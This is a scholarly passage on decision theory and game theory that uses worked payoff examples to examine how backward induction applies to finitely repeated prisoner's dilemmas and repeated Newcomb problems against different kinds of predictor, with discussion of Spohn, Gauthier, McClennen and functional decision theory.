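### Games with a second equilibrium

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a "folk theorem" for games of fixed length. Folk theorems describe the range of outcomes that repeated play can support. They showed that, under weak conditions, a long enough game can have almost any average payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The single game must be able to produce those payoffs, and each player must get at least what it could secure against opponents trying to keep its payoff down. The main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single game.

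To see how the extra equilibrium helps, suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a third move, joining a small shared project. Each player gets 2 if both join, and both get 0 if only one joins.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent joins | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the single game, mutual defection is still an equilibrium and mutual cooperation still is not. But mutual joining is now an equilibrium too, since a player whose partner joins gets 2 points by joining and 0 otherwise. The players might therefore settle on either 1 point each or 2 points each in the last round, and they can base that choice on how they played earlier.

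Suppose the players plan to cooperate in rounds 1 to 7 of a ten-round game and join the project in rounds 8 to 10. If either breaks the plan in the first seven rounds, both defect in every later round. A player who defects in round 7 gains 2 points at once but then gets 1 point instead of 2 in each of the last three rounds, for a net loss of 1 point. Defecting earlier loses even more. If the plan holds until round 8, neither player can gain by leaving the project, because the other is joining. If somebody has broken the plan, neither can gain by refusing to defect, because the other is defecting. Each player's moves are therefore its best at every point in the game, and each ends up with 27 points, compared with 20 for joining in every round and 10 for constant defection.

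However long the game is, the players need to spend only the last three rounds on the project. Each player averages 2.7 points per round over ten rounds and 2.97 over a hundred, so the average approaches the 3 points of full cooperation as the game gets longer. The players never cooperate in the final round, where they have to play one of the single game's equilibria.

The plan has a weakness, because after a betrayal in round 7 both players would be better off ignoring it and joining the project as planned, for 2 points each instead of 1. If they could talk, they might agree to do so, and a player who expected to be forgiven would have no reason to cooperate in round 7. The equilibrium holds only if each player expects the other to defect after a betrayal. The ordinary dilemma has a different problem, which is that the players have no reward to withhold.

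Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later extended the theorem by looking for the weakest conditions under which it holds. In a game with several players, not all of them need two equilibrium payoffs at the outset. If one player has them, the others can use the difference to make that player accept a move it would otherwise avoid, and this move may reward or punish a second player. The second player's good behaviour can then help to discipline a third, and so on. This process needs at least one player with two equilibrium payoffs to start, and in the prisoner's dilemma neither player has them.

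Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, argued that the debate had focused too much on whether a game is finite or infinite. They treat a repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game", and ask whether the end-game contains a severe enough threat. The threat need not be large compared with everything at stake in a long game, because it only has to stop cooperation from unwinding in the last few rounds. Once those rounds are secure, the players can punish earlier defections within the main part of the game. The end-game can contain a threat only if it has more than one equilibrium. Even having no last round does not always make cooperation possible. Benoît and Krishna describe an endless dilemma in which the players give the future less and less weight, and constant defection is still the only equilibrium outcome.

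A known final round removes the reason to cooperate earlier only if there is just one rational way to play that round. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, so anyone who defends cooperation in the ten-round dilemma has to reject one of the other five premises.

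## Repeated Newcomb problems and what the predictor looks at

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players want points, so each can work out what the other will do in the last round. Newcomb's problem, by contrast, doesn't state the predictor's payoffs or how it makes its forecasts. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) argues that the scenario does not fully specify the game the two parties are playing. In a single play, an agent that follows causal decision theory can ignore this gap, because the box is already full or empty however the predictor made its forecast. When the problem recurs, the predictor's method determines whether today's choice can affect tomorrow's box.

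### A predictor that reads the record

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem once a day for ten days, with the usual amounts in the boxes. The agent follows causal decision theory, wants as much money as possible over the ten days, and knows from the start that day 10 is the last. Each morning the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. The agent knows how the predictor makes its forecasts.

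A record-reading predictor forecasts the next choice from the agent's past choices alone. A very simple one expects the agent to repeat itself, so it fills today's box if the agent one-boxed yesterday and leaves it empty if the agent two-boxed. It has no record to read on day 1, and starts with a full box. The agent can reason as follows:

1. On day 10, the content of the opaque box depends on what the agent did on day 9, and there is no day 11. Two-boxing gains $1,000 and costs nothing, so the agent two-boxes.
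2. On day 9, two-boxing gains $1,000 but empties the box on day 10. The agent would be $999,000 worse off, so it one-boxes.
3. On each of days 1 to 8, the choice again affects only the next day's box. The sum is the same as on day 9, and the agent one-boxes.

The agent finds a full box every day. It collects $1,000,000 on each of the first nine days and $1,001,000 on the tenth, which makes $10,001,000. Other plans do worse:

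| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| One-box on days 1 to 9, two-box on day 10 | $10,001,000 |
| One-box every day | $10,000,000 |
| Two-box on days 5 and 10 only | $9,002,000 |
| Two-box on days 9 and 10 only | $9,002,000 |
| Two-box every day | $1,010,000 |

The agent knows from the start that it will defect on the last day, but it still has a reason to cooperate earlier. On the morning of day 10 the predictor looks at day 9, sees one-boxing, and fills the box. The predictor does not anticipate the last defection, so it costs the agent no money beforehand. The predictor is still right on nine days out of ten, far above the 50.05% accuracy threshold in the evidential calculation.

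The agent's plan matches the best reply to tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is to cooperate in every round but the last. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* uses that case to criticise how people describe repeated dilemmas. In a true prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the agent believes about its partner, so a round in which cooperating can be the best move against some possible partner is not a true dilemma for an agent that cares about its total. His point carries over to the ten boxes. On days 1 to 9, two-boxing raises the day's takings by $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, but it lowers the total. The agent therefore faces Newcomb's problem in the strict sense only on day 10, and a causal decision theorist who one-boxes on the earlier days has conceded nothing to the one-boxers in the original debate.

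A record can also grow so long that one more entry hardly matters. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of past days on which the agent one-boxed. In the ten-day series, an agent that has one-boxed for eight days would cut the chance of a full box on day 10 from 100% to 89% by two-boxing on day 9. It would lose about $111,000 in expectation, so it still one-boxes. In a series of 10,000 days, two-boxing on day 9,999 would lower the chance of a full box on the last day by only 0.01 percentage points, which is worth about $100, so the agent would take both boxes. By the same calculation for earlier days, it would one-box for the first 9,990 days and two-box on the last ten, so defection spreads back only to day 9,991.

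### A predictor that anticipates the last day

An anticipating predictor forecasts the agent's next choice from how the agent reasons, including about the last day. In the second worked example, this predictor never errs, and the agent knows it.

1. On day 10, the agent will two-box whatever it did before, because nothing comes afterwards. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, even after nine days of one-boxing.
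2. On day 9, one-boxing would cost the agent $1,000 and could not fill the box on day 10. The agent two-boxes, and since the predictor saw this coming too, the box on day 9 is empty.
3. On day 8, the agent already knows that the last two boxes will be empty whatever it does. It two-boxes again, and the same step applies on every earlier day.

The agent finds all ten opaque boxes empty and leaves with $10,000 from the clear ones. An agent known to one-box every day would find all ten opaque boxes full and collect $10,000,000.

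Most of this difference comes from what the agent believes about the predictor. If the agent mistakes an anticipating predictor for a record-reading one, it plans to one-box through day 9. The predictor foresees this and fills the opaque box on each of those nine days. On day 10 the agent two-boxes and finds the opaque box empty, so its total is $9,001,000. The table shows how the agent's belief combines with the predictor's real method.

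| | Predictor reads the record | Predictor anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believes that it reads the record | $10,001,000 | $9,001,000 |
| Agent believes that it anticipates | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

(The $1,010,000 assumes that the agent keeps its belief after finding a million in the box on day 1, which ought to make it think again.)

In the top row, the predictor's foresight costs the agent one full box, on the last day. The agent loses the other nine only if it knows about that foresight and concludes that one-boxing on day 9 is pointless. Falsely believing that the predictor lacks foresight would therefore be worth nearly $9 million to the agent.

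An anticipating predictor could still discourage two-boxing before the last day by other means. In *Strategic Rationality*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reports Teddy Seidenfeld's suggestion of making the continuation of a repeated prisoner's dilemma depend on past cooperation. In the Newcomb case, the predictor would return tomorrow only if the agent one-boxes today. The agent still two-boxes on day 10 and finds the opaque box empty, but it can collect the $1,000 in the clear box that day only if it one-boxed on day 9. Two-boxing on day 9 would gain it $1,000 that day and lose it $1,000 the next, so it would break even.

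If the clear box held $2,000 on day 10, the agent would strictly prefer to one-box on day 9. The predictor would foresee this and fill the opaque box on day 9. That million dollars would give the agent a reason to keep the series going on day 8, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The agent would end up with $9,002,000. The predictor can still use the clear box as a reward on the last day, even though it will leave the opaque box empty.

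### A small chance that yesterday counts

A predictor might use the record and also think ahead. Suppose one-boxing today raises the chance of a full box tomorrow by *d*. Day 10 is the last day, so the agent two-boxes. On day 9, one-boxing costs $1,000 and brings an expected gain of *d* × $1,000,000 on day 10, so it is worthwhile if *d* is more than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If the effect is equally large on each earlier day, the same threshold applies, because a higher chance of a full box tomorrow is worth the same whether the agent then takes one box or two.

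In a third example, the total changes sharply at this threshold. Each morning, independently of other mornings, the predictor goes by yesterday's choice alone with probability *w*, and otherwise predicts today's choice without error. On day 1 there is no earlier choice, so if the predictor goes by the record, it fills the box, as before. With this predictor, one-boxing today raises the chance of a full box tomorrow by *w*.

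| Chance that the predictor goes by the record | What the agent does | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Two-boxes every day | $10,000 |
| 0.05% | Two-boxes every day | $10,500 |
| 0.2% | One-boxes until day 9 | $9,003,000 |
| 10% | One-boxes until day 9 | $9,101,000 |
| 100% | One-boxes until day 9 | $10,001,000 |

Increasing the chance that the predictor goes by the record from 0.05% to 0.2% raises the total from about $10,000 to about $9 million. At 0.2%, the record matters enough that the agent one-boxes on days 1 to 9. The predictor foresees this and fills those boxes, which it would have left empty at 0.05%. Only the box on day 10 still depends on whether the predictor goes by the record.

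The threshold is this low because the prize is a thousand times the $1,000 that one-boxing gives up. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, cut the prize to $10,000. With his amounts, one-boxing today would have to raise the chance of a full box tomorrow by more than 10 percentage points. The threshold is much higher in the prisoner's dilemma. In round 9, an agent with a cooperative partner gives up 2 points by cooperating. If this makes the partner cooperate in round 10, the agent gets 5 points there instead of 1, a gain of 4. Cooperating in round 9 is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in round 10 by more than 50 percentage points.

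The number *d* has to measure an effect of the agent's choice, not just a correlation between one-boxing and full boxes. Against the pure anticipating predictor, one-boxers always find the million and two-boxers never do, yet *d* is zero because today's choice does not affect tomorrow's forecast.

### A predictor that solves the game

The anticipating predictor has foresight by stipulation. Game theorists have also modelled the predictor as a player that wants to be right and makes its forecast by solving the game. In one single-play model, the predictor first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The agent then chooses, believing that with some probability *p* the predictor will see the choice and be able to correct the contents. Both parties know *p*.

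The predictor reasons backward from the end of the game. If it gets a second move, it will make the box match the agent's choice, because it wants to be right. One-boxing therefore gives the agent an extra chance *p* of a million at a cost of $1,000, which is worthwhile once *p* reaches 0.1%. The predictor can make the same calculation, so it fills the box at the outset if *p* is at least 0.1% and leaves it empty otherwise. Its forecast is correct every time, even though it hasn't seen the agent choose before.

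The 0.1% figure is the same as in the mixed case because the agent is again giving up $1,000 for a chance to bring about a million. Here, though, the million is in today's box, so the incentive is just as strong on the last day. If the two parties played this game on ten days with *p* above 0.1%, the agent would one-box on all ten and collect $10,000,000, and the backward argument would have no final defection to start from. A causal decision theorist could fairly object that the choice can now affect today's box, which the original problem rules out. Setting *p* to zero restores that condition, and the agent again two-boxes every day and collects $10,000.

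To solve the game, the predictor must also know how the agent feels about risk. Suppose that *p* is exactly 0.1% and the agent is a gambler who values each sum of money by its square. If this agent expects an empty box, it one-boxes for the small chance that the predictor will correct the contents to a million. If it expects a full box, it two-boxes, because the extra $1,000 is worth the small risk of losing the million. Either forecast gives the agent a reason to do the opposite, so the predictor can't safely settle on one.

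### Replicas and Sorensen's repeated puzzles

Lewis argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his version, any process that could justify a forecast, such as running a replica of the agent, can determine the payout. Causal decision theorists take both boxes in a single play whichever process is used, but over ten days the process matters a great deal. Although looking up yesterday's choice and running a replica both forecast well, the agent gets $10,001,000 against the first and far less against a replica that knows which day is the last.

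In *The Iterated Versions of Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (*Synthese*, 1985), Roy Sorensen noted that when a replica plays the predictor's part, any finite number of repetitions still leads to two-boxing, and both parties end up with a low payoff. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets a million if the other leaves his thousand. If the prisoners play this once a day for ten days, both take the thousand on day 10. Since both know this on day 9, leaving the thousand then would achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. Each finishes with $10,000, but would have had $10,000,000 if both had left the thousand every day.

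Even if the replica remembers every earlier day perfectly, it ignores the record on day 10 because it can take its own thousand and its choice can't affect any later day. A record-reading predictor has no thousand to take, so it follows its rule and fills the last box.

One possible way to prevent the unwinding is to deny that replicas would take the money on day 10. Davis argued in 1977 that players in a prisoner's dilemma should rely on what Sorensen called the mirror principle. In Sorensen's wording, as Spohn quotes it, two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice, unless they choose at random. If both prisoners are certain of this, they can rule out the two outcomes in which only one of them takes the thousand. Of the other two, both prefer the one in which neither does. This argument would apply on day 10 as much as on day 1, so the unwinding would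 never begin.

Spohn accepts the mirror principle but denies that it supports cooperation. If the prisoners take it to mean that one choice influences the other, they are wrong about the causes. Otherwise, they can infer from it only that their choices will match, not which choice both will make. If each reasons by standard game theory, each will expect to defect and, by the mirror principle, will expect the other to defect too. To derive cooperation from the principle, Davis needs a separate account of why a rational agent would cooperate.

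### Does repetition explain the appeal of one-boxing?

Christoph Schmidt-Petri recommends one-boxing only when the problem recurs indefinitely. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, he uses the contrast with a single play to explain why people disagree. He thinks the standard story does not settle whether the agent plays once or repeatedly, so one-boxers may be picturing a series and two-boxers a single occasion. Each group would then be right about the case it has in mind.

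In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) gives the agent and the predictor some kind of history. The agent trusts the predictor partly because, as far as the agent knows, it has never been wrong about the agent's own choices. The agent also knows that it has often been right about other people in the same situation. In Mackie's retelling, the predictor has been right about everyone who has played so far, but this agent may be playing only once. Neither version guarantees the agent another turn, and past forecasts give the agent no reason to one-box today unless today's choice will affect a later box.

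Schmidt-Petri's advice to take both boxes in a single play holds against all three predictors in the worked examples, as long as the agent reasons causally and cannot affect what is in the box. His advice to one-box in an indefinite series holds against the record-reading predictor, but an agent that knows the series will end after ten days has the same reason to one-box on the first nine. The same holds for the mixed predictor if it gives enough weight to the previous day's choice.

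Against an anticipating predictor, an endless series gives the agent a reason to one-box only if its later conduct depends on what it does now. If it will two-box tomorrow whatever it does today, the predictor will leave tomorrow's box empty. Suppose instead that the agent will one-box as long as it has never two-boxed, but will always two-box after a lapse, and that the predictor foresees this. Two-boxing today would then gain the agent $1,000 and lose it a million on every later day, so it has good reason to stick to its plan. But an agent that always two-boxes has no reason to change either, since one day of one-boxing would not alter the forecast for the next. One-boxing can therefore be reasonable in an endless series against this predictor, but it is not the only reasonable course. In a series with a known last day, the first agent's plan fails because the agent will two-box at the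 end whether or not it has lapsed.

Schmidt-Petri also argues from the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma that two players who both try to maximise their payoffs will behave alike, whether they play once or repeatedly. He concludes that an accurate forecast is unsurprising and that the story doesn't need a supernatural predictor. The record-reading predictor supports the second conclusion, since it gets nine forecasts out of ten right simply by assuming that the agent will repeat its past behaviour. But it doesn't fit his explanation, because it isn't maximising anything, and on day 10 it "cooperates" while the agent defects.

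The symmetry depends on the predictor's preferences. Sobel maintained that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoner's dilemmas. In those versions, two-boxing with a forecast of two-boxing is an equilibrium, but both parties would prefer one-boxing with a forecast of one-boxing. A predictor that cares only about being right lacks this preference, because it is equally content with either correct forecast. Results about the repeated dilemma therefore do not automatically apply to it.

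José Luis Bermúdez raised a related objection, based on the difference between parametric choice, in which the agent faces a fixed environment, and strategic choice, in which it faces another chooser. Badici replies that Newcomb's problem has enough game-theoretic elements for two of them, side by side, to count as a strategic game. The ten-day examples suggest that whether the choice is strategic depends on the predictor. An agent facing a record-reading predictor needs to know only the predictor's rule, while an agent facing a replica has to work out what another chooser will do as that chooser works out the same thing about the agent.

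Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, offers a competing explanation, tracing the appeal of one-boxing to cooperative reasoning. She argues that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma attracts people because the two players together have the power to bring about an outcome they agree on. People may naturally assume, without warrant, that the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem share such a power. This explanation does not require anyone to imagine a second meeting, so it could account for one-boxers who are clear that the agent will play only once, whom Schmidt-Petri's explanation does not cover.

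### The same choice seen from the day before

Spohn agrees with causal decision theorists that an agent should take both boxes in a single Newcomb problem. In the repeated problem, he noticed that the agent's view of a choice changes as the day of the choice approaches. From the standpoint of any given moment, the predictor's next forecast is independent of the agent's next choice, but from an earlier standpoint the two are correlated.

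Suppose that an anticipating predictor is right 99% of the time. On the evening of day 4, the agent thinks about day 5, before it has chosen and before the predictor has made its forecast. If the agent one-boxes, the box will very probably be full, and the day will be worth $990,000 on average. If it two-boxes, the day will be worth $11,000 on average. The agent therefore hopes that it will one-box. The next morning, the box is already full or empty, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case, although the agent has learned nothing overnight about the predictor or the money.

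Spohn argues that, on the standard theory, the agent's hope on the evening of day 4 could not give it a reason to one-box on day 5. To regard tomorrow's choice as open, the agent must think that it might wake up with either of two sets of beliefs, one that favours one-boxing and one that favours two-boxing. But tomorrow it will treat that day's forecast as settled, so it could favour one-boxing only if it believed that doing so would help on day 6 or later. One-boxing on day 6 would in turn need support from a belief about day 7, and so on until day 10, when there is no later day to influence. Spohn therefore describes the result as a "castle in the air" that collapses in the last play.

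This is backward induction again, but applied to the agent's beliefs about itself. On the evening of day 4, the agent can truly say that one-boxers will find a million on day 5, but it can also work out that it will not be one of them. With the record-reading predictor, by contrast, a fixed rule makes the contents of the box on day 10 depend on the choice on day 9. The agent can therefore expect to one-box on day 9 even if it expects no benefit after day 10.

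Spohn considers the repeated problem a trap and compares it to a desire to eat that comes from frustration and that eating does not satisfy. The trouble there lies in how the desire arises, whereas the agent facing the boxes has sensible desires and is trapped by how its beliefs change over time. Spohn proposes that an agent who understands this should come to value its options differently, so that one-boxing is the better choice when it has to choose.

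## Must a rational agent defect in the last encounter?

Backward induction starts from the premise that a rational agent defects in the last encounter, whatever has happened before. Spohn's suggestion that an agent should come to value its options differently is one of several attempts to reject this premise. If a rational agent would cooperate in the last encounter, the argument for defecting earlier may fail at its first step.

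The premise could fail in two ways. First, cooperating might be rational in any single round. An agent would then cooperate in round 10 and, for the same reason, in rounds 1 to 9, without needing later rounds as an incentive. Second, an agent might cooperate in round 10 only if the earlier rounds went well. The other player would then have a reason to cooperate earlier, because defecting could lose them that cooperation in round 10.

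### A hundred rounds with a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a version of the problem in a 2008 blog post, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. He had argued in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that people find it hard to imagine the puzzle properly, because they are born with a sense of fairness and do not want to exploit a partner who cooperates. He therefore replaced the partner with the Paperclipper, a superintelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips. Humanity plays for about a million human lives in each round, and both sides know there will be exactly 100 rounds.

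If both players reason backwards from round 100, they defect every time, and humanity loses roughly 100 million lives that mutual cooperation would have saved. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could really think this was rational. One reader replied that humanity should at least defect at the end, since "cooperating on the hundredth go can't help you in any way" and would kill a million people. Yudkowsky thought it inconsistent to accept this reasoning for a single round and then look for excuses to reject its consequences over a hundred rounds.

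### Binding oneself before the forecast

Causal decision theorists accept the premise, but some of them allow that an agent has good reason to turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people who can make resolutions that they cannot later reconsider. Such a person could resolve to take one box before the predictor examines them, and so cause the predictor to put in the million.

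The agent's best resolution depends on whether there are earlier rounds to protect. Suppose it faces a Newcomb problem on each of ten days, with a predictor that foresees every choice without error. It can bind itself before day 1, and it reasons causally about any choice it leaves open.

| What the agent binds itself to do | Total over ten days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 |
| One-box on day 10, whatever happens | $1,009,000 |
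| One-box on day 10 if it has one-boxed on days 1 to 9 | $10,000,000 |
| One-box every day | $10,000,000 |

If the agent promises unconditionally to one-box on day 10, the predictor fills only that day's box. The agent will get the million on day 10 whatever it does on day 9, so it two-boxes on day 9 and on every day before it. With the conditional promise, two-boxing on day 9 would gain the agent $1,000 but free it to two-box on day 10, so the predictor would leave the day 10 box empty. The agent would lose $999,000 on day 10, so it one-boxes on day 9. The prospect of the same loss keeps it one-boxing from day 1, so a single binding condition on the last day is enough to get all ten boxes filled.

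Being able to bind oneself also separates Newcomb's problem from the medical cases that causal decision theorists compare it to. In Yudkowsky's example, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and tend to die of throat abscesses, although the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Nobody has a reason to swear off gum in advance, because doing so could not change their genes, whereas a resolution to one-box can change what a predictor does. Nozick had asked one-boxers how the two kinds of case differ, and this is at least one difference that a causal decision theorist has to recognise.

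Binding works only if the agent has a way to hold itself to a choice it will later want to abandon, which Parfit's traveller did not have. It must also hear of the game before the predictor studies the agent.

Some people find it odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend escaping its own later recommendations. Spohn, who defended two-boxing for more than twenty years, came to share this doubt. He rejects Lewis's answer that the game simply rewards irrational people in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, and says that rationality should show in "the adaptability to the conditions of success". Lewis's defenders can reply that binding oneself in advance is a form of adaptation, and that an agent who cannot do so has been unlucky.

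### When the forecast is visible

An agent that follows evidential decision theory one-boxes even in a single play, so it one-boxes on day 10 even though there is no day 11. It one-boxes on each earlier day for the same reason, and backward induction has no final defection to start from.

But the same agent would not pay the driver who drove it out of the desert, because by then it has seen the result of her prediction. Suppose the predictor and the driver are each right 99% of the time.

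| | Chance of the million, or of rescue, if the agent gives up $1,000 | Chance if it keeps $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10, with the opaque box still closed | 99% | 1% |
| In the city, after the ride | 100% | 100% |

With the box closed, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. In the city, paying is a loss of $1,000. Hume's early farmer would be in the same position if his neighbour had helped him, so on this theory he would not return the favour.

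The agent can therefore be worse off for being better informed. Suppose that, before the forecast, it can choose whether the second box will be opaque or made of glass. If the box were glass, the agent would take both boxes whatever it saw inside. A predictor that was right 99% of the time would foresee this and usually leave the second box empty, so the agent would expect to win only $11,000. It would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box opaque.

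Even the advice to one-box on a closed box is open to dispute. Spohn describes an argument that Ellery Eells made in 1982. The predictor presumably forecasts the choice from the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires has that evidence before it chooses, so it learns nothing more about the box from its choice. It should then regard the box as just as likely to be full whether it takes one box or both, and take both. If Eells is right, evidential decision theory leads agents to cooperate in the last encounter only if they don't know their own beliefs and desires very well.

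### Partners who reason alike

If similar reasoners choose alike, as Davis's mirror principle holds, then two such players in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma would get 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced a similar idea in 1983 and called it "superrationality". A superrational player takes into account that the other players are superrational too, and so expects them to reach the same answer.

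In the ten-round game, the idea applies to whole plans. If both players must start defecting in the same round, if at all, their best shared plan is to cooperate to the end, which gives each 30 points, compared with 28 if they start defecting in round 10. Neither can gain the extra 2 points from defecting one round before the partner, because the partner would start in that round too.

Spohn's objection to the mirror principle applies to whole plans too, since two players who always defect also have matching plans. He later accepted Davis's conclusion but still called the argument "much too quick", because it leaves out how rational players come to cooperate.

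It is also hard to know when two reasoners are alike enough. Some readers of Yudkowsky's example thought that humanity and the Paperclipper could choose by the same method while valuing different things, and that identical methods given identical problems must produce identical moves. Others objected that nobody could know this about the Paperclipper without seeing how it worked. In the hitchhiker case, the driver decides whether to stop and the traveller decides whether to pay, so they face different choices and the principle gives neither of them any guidance.

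### Choosing a plan instead of an act

Gauthier, the philosopher Edward McClennen, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that a rational agent must defect in the last encounter. They hold that an agent should not assess its last act separately from the plan or decision method that produced it.

Gauthier's version is constrained maximisation, which he set out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even where it could gain by exploiting them, and defects against everyone else. *Assure and Threaten* defends keeping an assurance when giving and keeping it leaves the agent better off than never giving it. The farmer bound for Florida gets 3 if he gives his word and keeps it, and 1 if he never gives it. He can't get 5 by planning to break his word, because his neighbour would detect the plan. So he should give his word and,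 after the harvest, keep it. Gauthier did not extend this to failed threats, since carrying one out leaves the agent worse off than never having made it.

McClennen calls his version resolute choice. Spohn contrasts it with "sophisticated" choice, in which an agent predicts what it will later want to do and chooses the best present act given that prediction. Backward induction is sophisticated choice applied from the last round to the first. A resolute agent instead chooses its present and future acts together as a plan, then carries it out.

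One of McClennen's examples, which Yudkowsky retells, shows what a resolute agent gains. Row moves first and Column second, and their payoffs are listed in that order.

| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets 1 point more by taking advantage, whatever Row has done. A sophisticated Column will therefore take advantage, and Row, who foresees this, plays safe, so each gets 2. If Row can see that Column is resolved to hold back, Row gets 4 by trusting and 3 by playing safe. Row therefore trusts, and Column gets 3 instead of 2, even though it has given up the move that is better for it whatever Row does.

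The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka devised in 1983, is a harder test of resolute choice. In Spohn's telling, a rich neuroscientist offers someone $1,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows a firm intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes three hours of sickness but no lasting harm, and the payment depends only on the scan. By noon the money has either arrived or not, so there is no longer any reason to drink. Someone who knows this in advance seems unable to form the intention. A resolute person, however, decides to drink, gets the money, and drinks.

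*Functional Decision Theory* applies a similar idea to the agent's method of deciding. Its rule is that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. When the traveller meets the driver, this function determines both whether he pays in the city and what she finds when she works out what he will do. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the agent's decision function is in this sense an input to the predictor's own. The driver probably stops if the function's output is "pay" and probably drives on if it is "keep the money".

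This matters even if the driver is not very accurate. The 2020 paper calculates an expected loss of $700,000 for an agent with a 70% chance of dying in the desert and a 30% chance of getting home for free. A traveller who will not pay faces those odds if the driver is right 70% of the time. With the same driver, a traveller who will pay the usual $1,000 has a 30% chance of dying and an expected loss of $300,700.

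A functional decision theorist does not cooperate in every last encounter. A predictor that only reads the record fills the box on day 10 because of what the agent did on day 9. It never examines how the agent decides about day 10, so the agent can take both boxes that day and lose nothing. Yudkowsky's answer to his own hundred-round puzzle was also conditional. He would cooperate with the Paperclipper in the last round as well as the first if he thought it would one-box in a Newcomb problem where he was the predictor. If it did not behave as he expected, he might switch to tit for tat.

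All three theories require the agent to pay for something it already has. The traveller in the city is safe, and keeping his $1,000 will not send him back to the desert. Causal decision theorists can accept everything that Gauthier, McClennen and Yudkowsky say about the value of being a person who pays, and still deny that this makes paying rational, just as a hot temper might be useful to have but foolish to act on. Functional decision theory has a further difficulty, because it is unclear how to work out what would have happened if a fixed function had given a different output. Doing so means imagining that a mathematical fact were false.

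### Feigned commitment

Even if commitment is useful, an agent might do better still by appearing committed and then defecting. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?*, a discussion post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection about the emotions that lead people to stay loyal to one another. It argues that "Bluffing out-competes commitment," because anyone who could fake loyalty would get the same cooperation as a loyal person without having to cooperate in return.

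A long series does not remove the problem if it has a known end. An agent exposed as a bluffer would lose the benefits of later cooperation, but after the last round there are none to lose. Once everyone bluffs in that round, the reason to be sincere in the round before disappears too, and so on back to the first, just as it did with cooperation. In the end nobody believes assurances or bothers to give them.

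The usual reply is that a good enough predictor can tell a real commitment from a false one. How good it has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose the hitchhiker's fare is 100, a night in the desert is as bad as losing 500, and the driver refuses anyone who looks dishonest to her.

| Driver's accuracy | Average result for a traveller who will pay | Average result for one who is pretending |
|---|---|---|
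| 50% | −300 | −250 |
| 60% | −260 | −300 |
| 90% | −140 | −450 |
| 99% | −104 | −495 |

Sincerity is the better policy once the driver's accuracy exceeds five-ninths, or about 56%. The threshold is 71% in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner that cooperates only with players who look committed. It is also 71% with a partner that tends to make the same move as the agent.

The table assumes that the driver acts on her suspicions. If the trip costs her only 20 and half of all travellers would pay, she does better to stop for everyone unless her accuracy is above 80%. Below that level, a pretender gets a ride without paying. But if this leads more people to pretend, the drivers' best response changes. At 70% accuracy, a driver should start to refuse dishonest-looking travellers once fewer than about 37% of all travellers would pay. A pretender then loses 350 on average and a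 sincere traveller 220. Pretending can therefore succeed only while enough other travellers are sincere.

In a series, a pretender also has the advantage of a spotless record until the final round, so nobody can detect it from its past behaviour. In the ten-day Newcomb problem, an agent that one-boxes for nine days and then two-boxes gets $1,000 more than a consistent one-boxer if the predictor relies on the record, and $999,000 less if the predictor anticipates the switch. Pretending is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the predictor relies on the record.

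Half-meant resolutions also fail against a reliable detector. Spohn points out that someone in the toxin puzzle who leaves open the slightest possibility of reconsidering, or who secretly hopes to be unable to swallow, does not have the intention that the scanner detects. According to the LessWrong post, real commitment is similarly better when the other party is good at spotting bluffs, but people probably aren't always good at this. Poker players and con artists, for example, make a living from bluffs that go undetected.

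Detection gives an agent a reason to be sincere when the forecast is made, but no reason to keep its word afterwards, when there is nothing left to detect. No detector could catch an agent that sincerely meant to pay and then changes its mind in the city for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Advocates of resolute choice have to say that this agent is making a mistake, but they cannot point to anything it stands to lose.

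### Spohn's first remedy: a change in what the agent values

Spohn thought it a "scandal" that there was no fully rational account of cooperation in a repeated dilemma of known length. He was not satisfied with explanations that rely on players' mistakes or ignorance. If cooperation is reasonable for ordinary people, he argued, it should be even more reasonable for perfectly rational ones.

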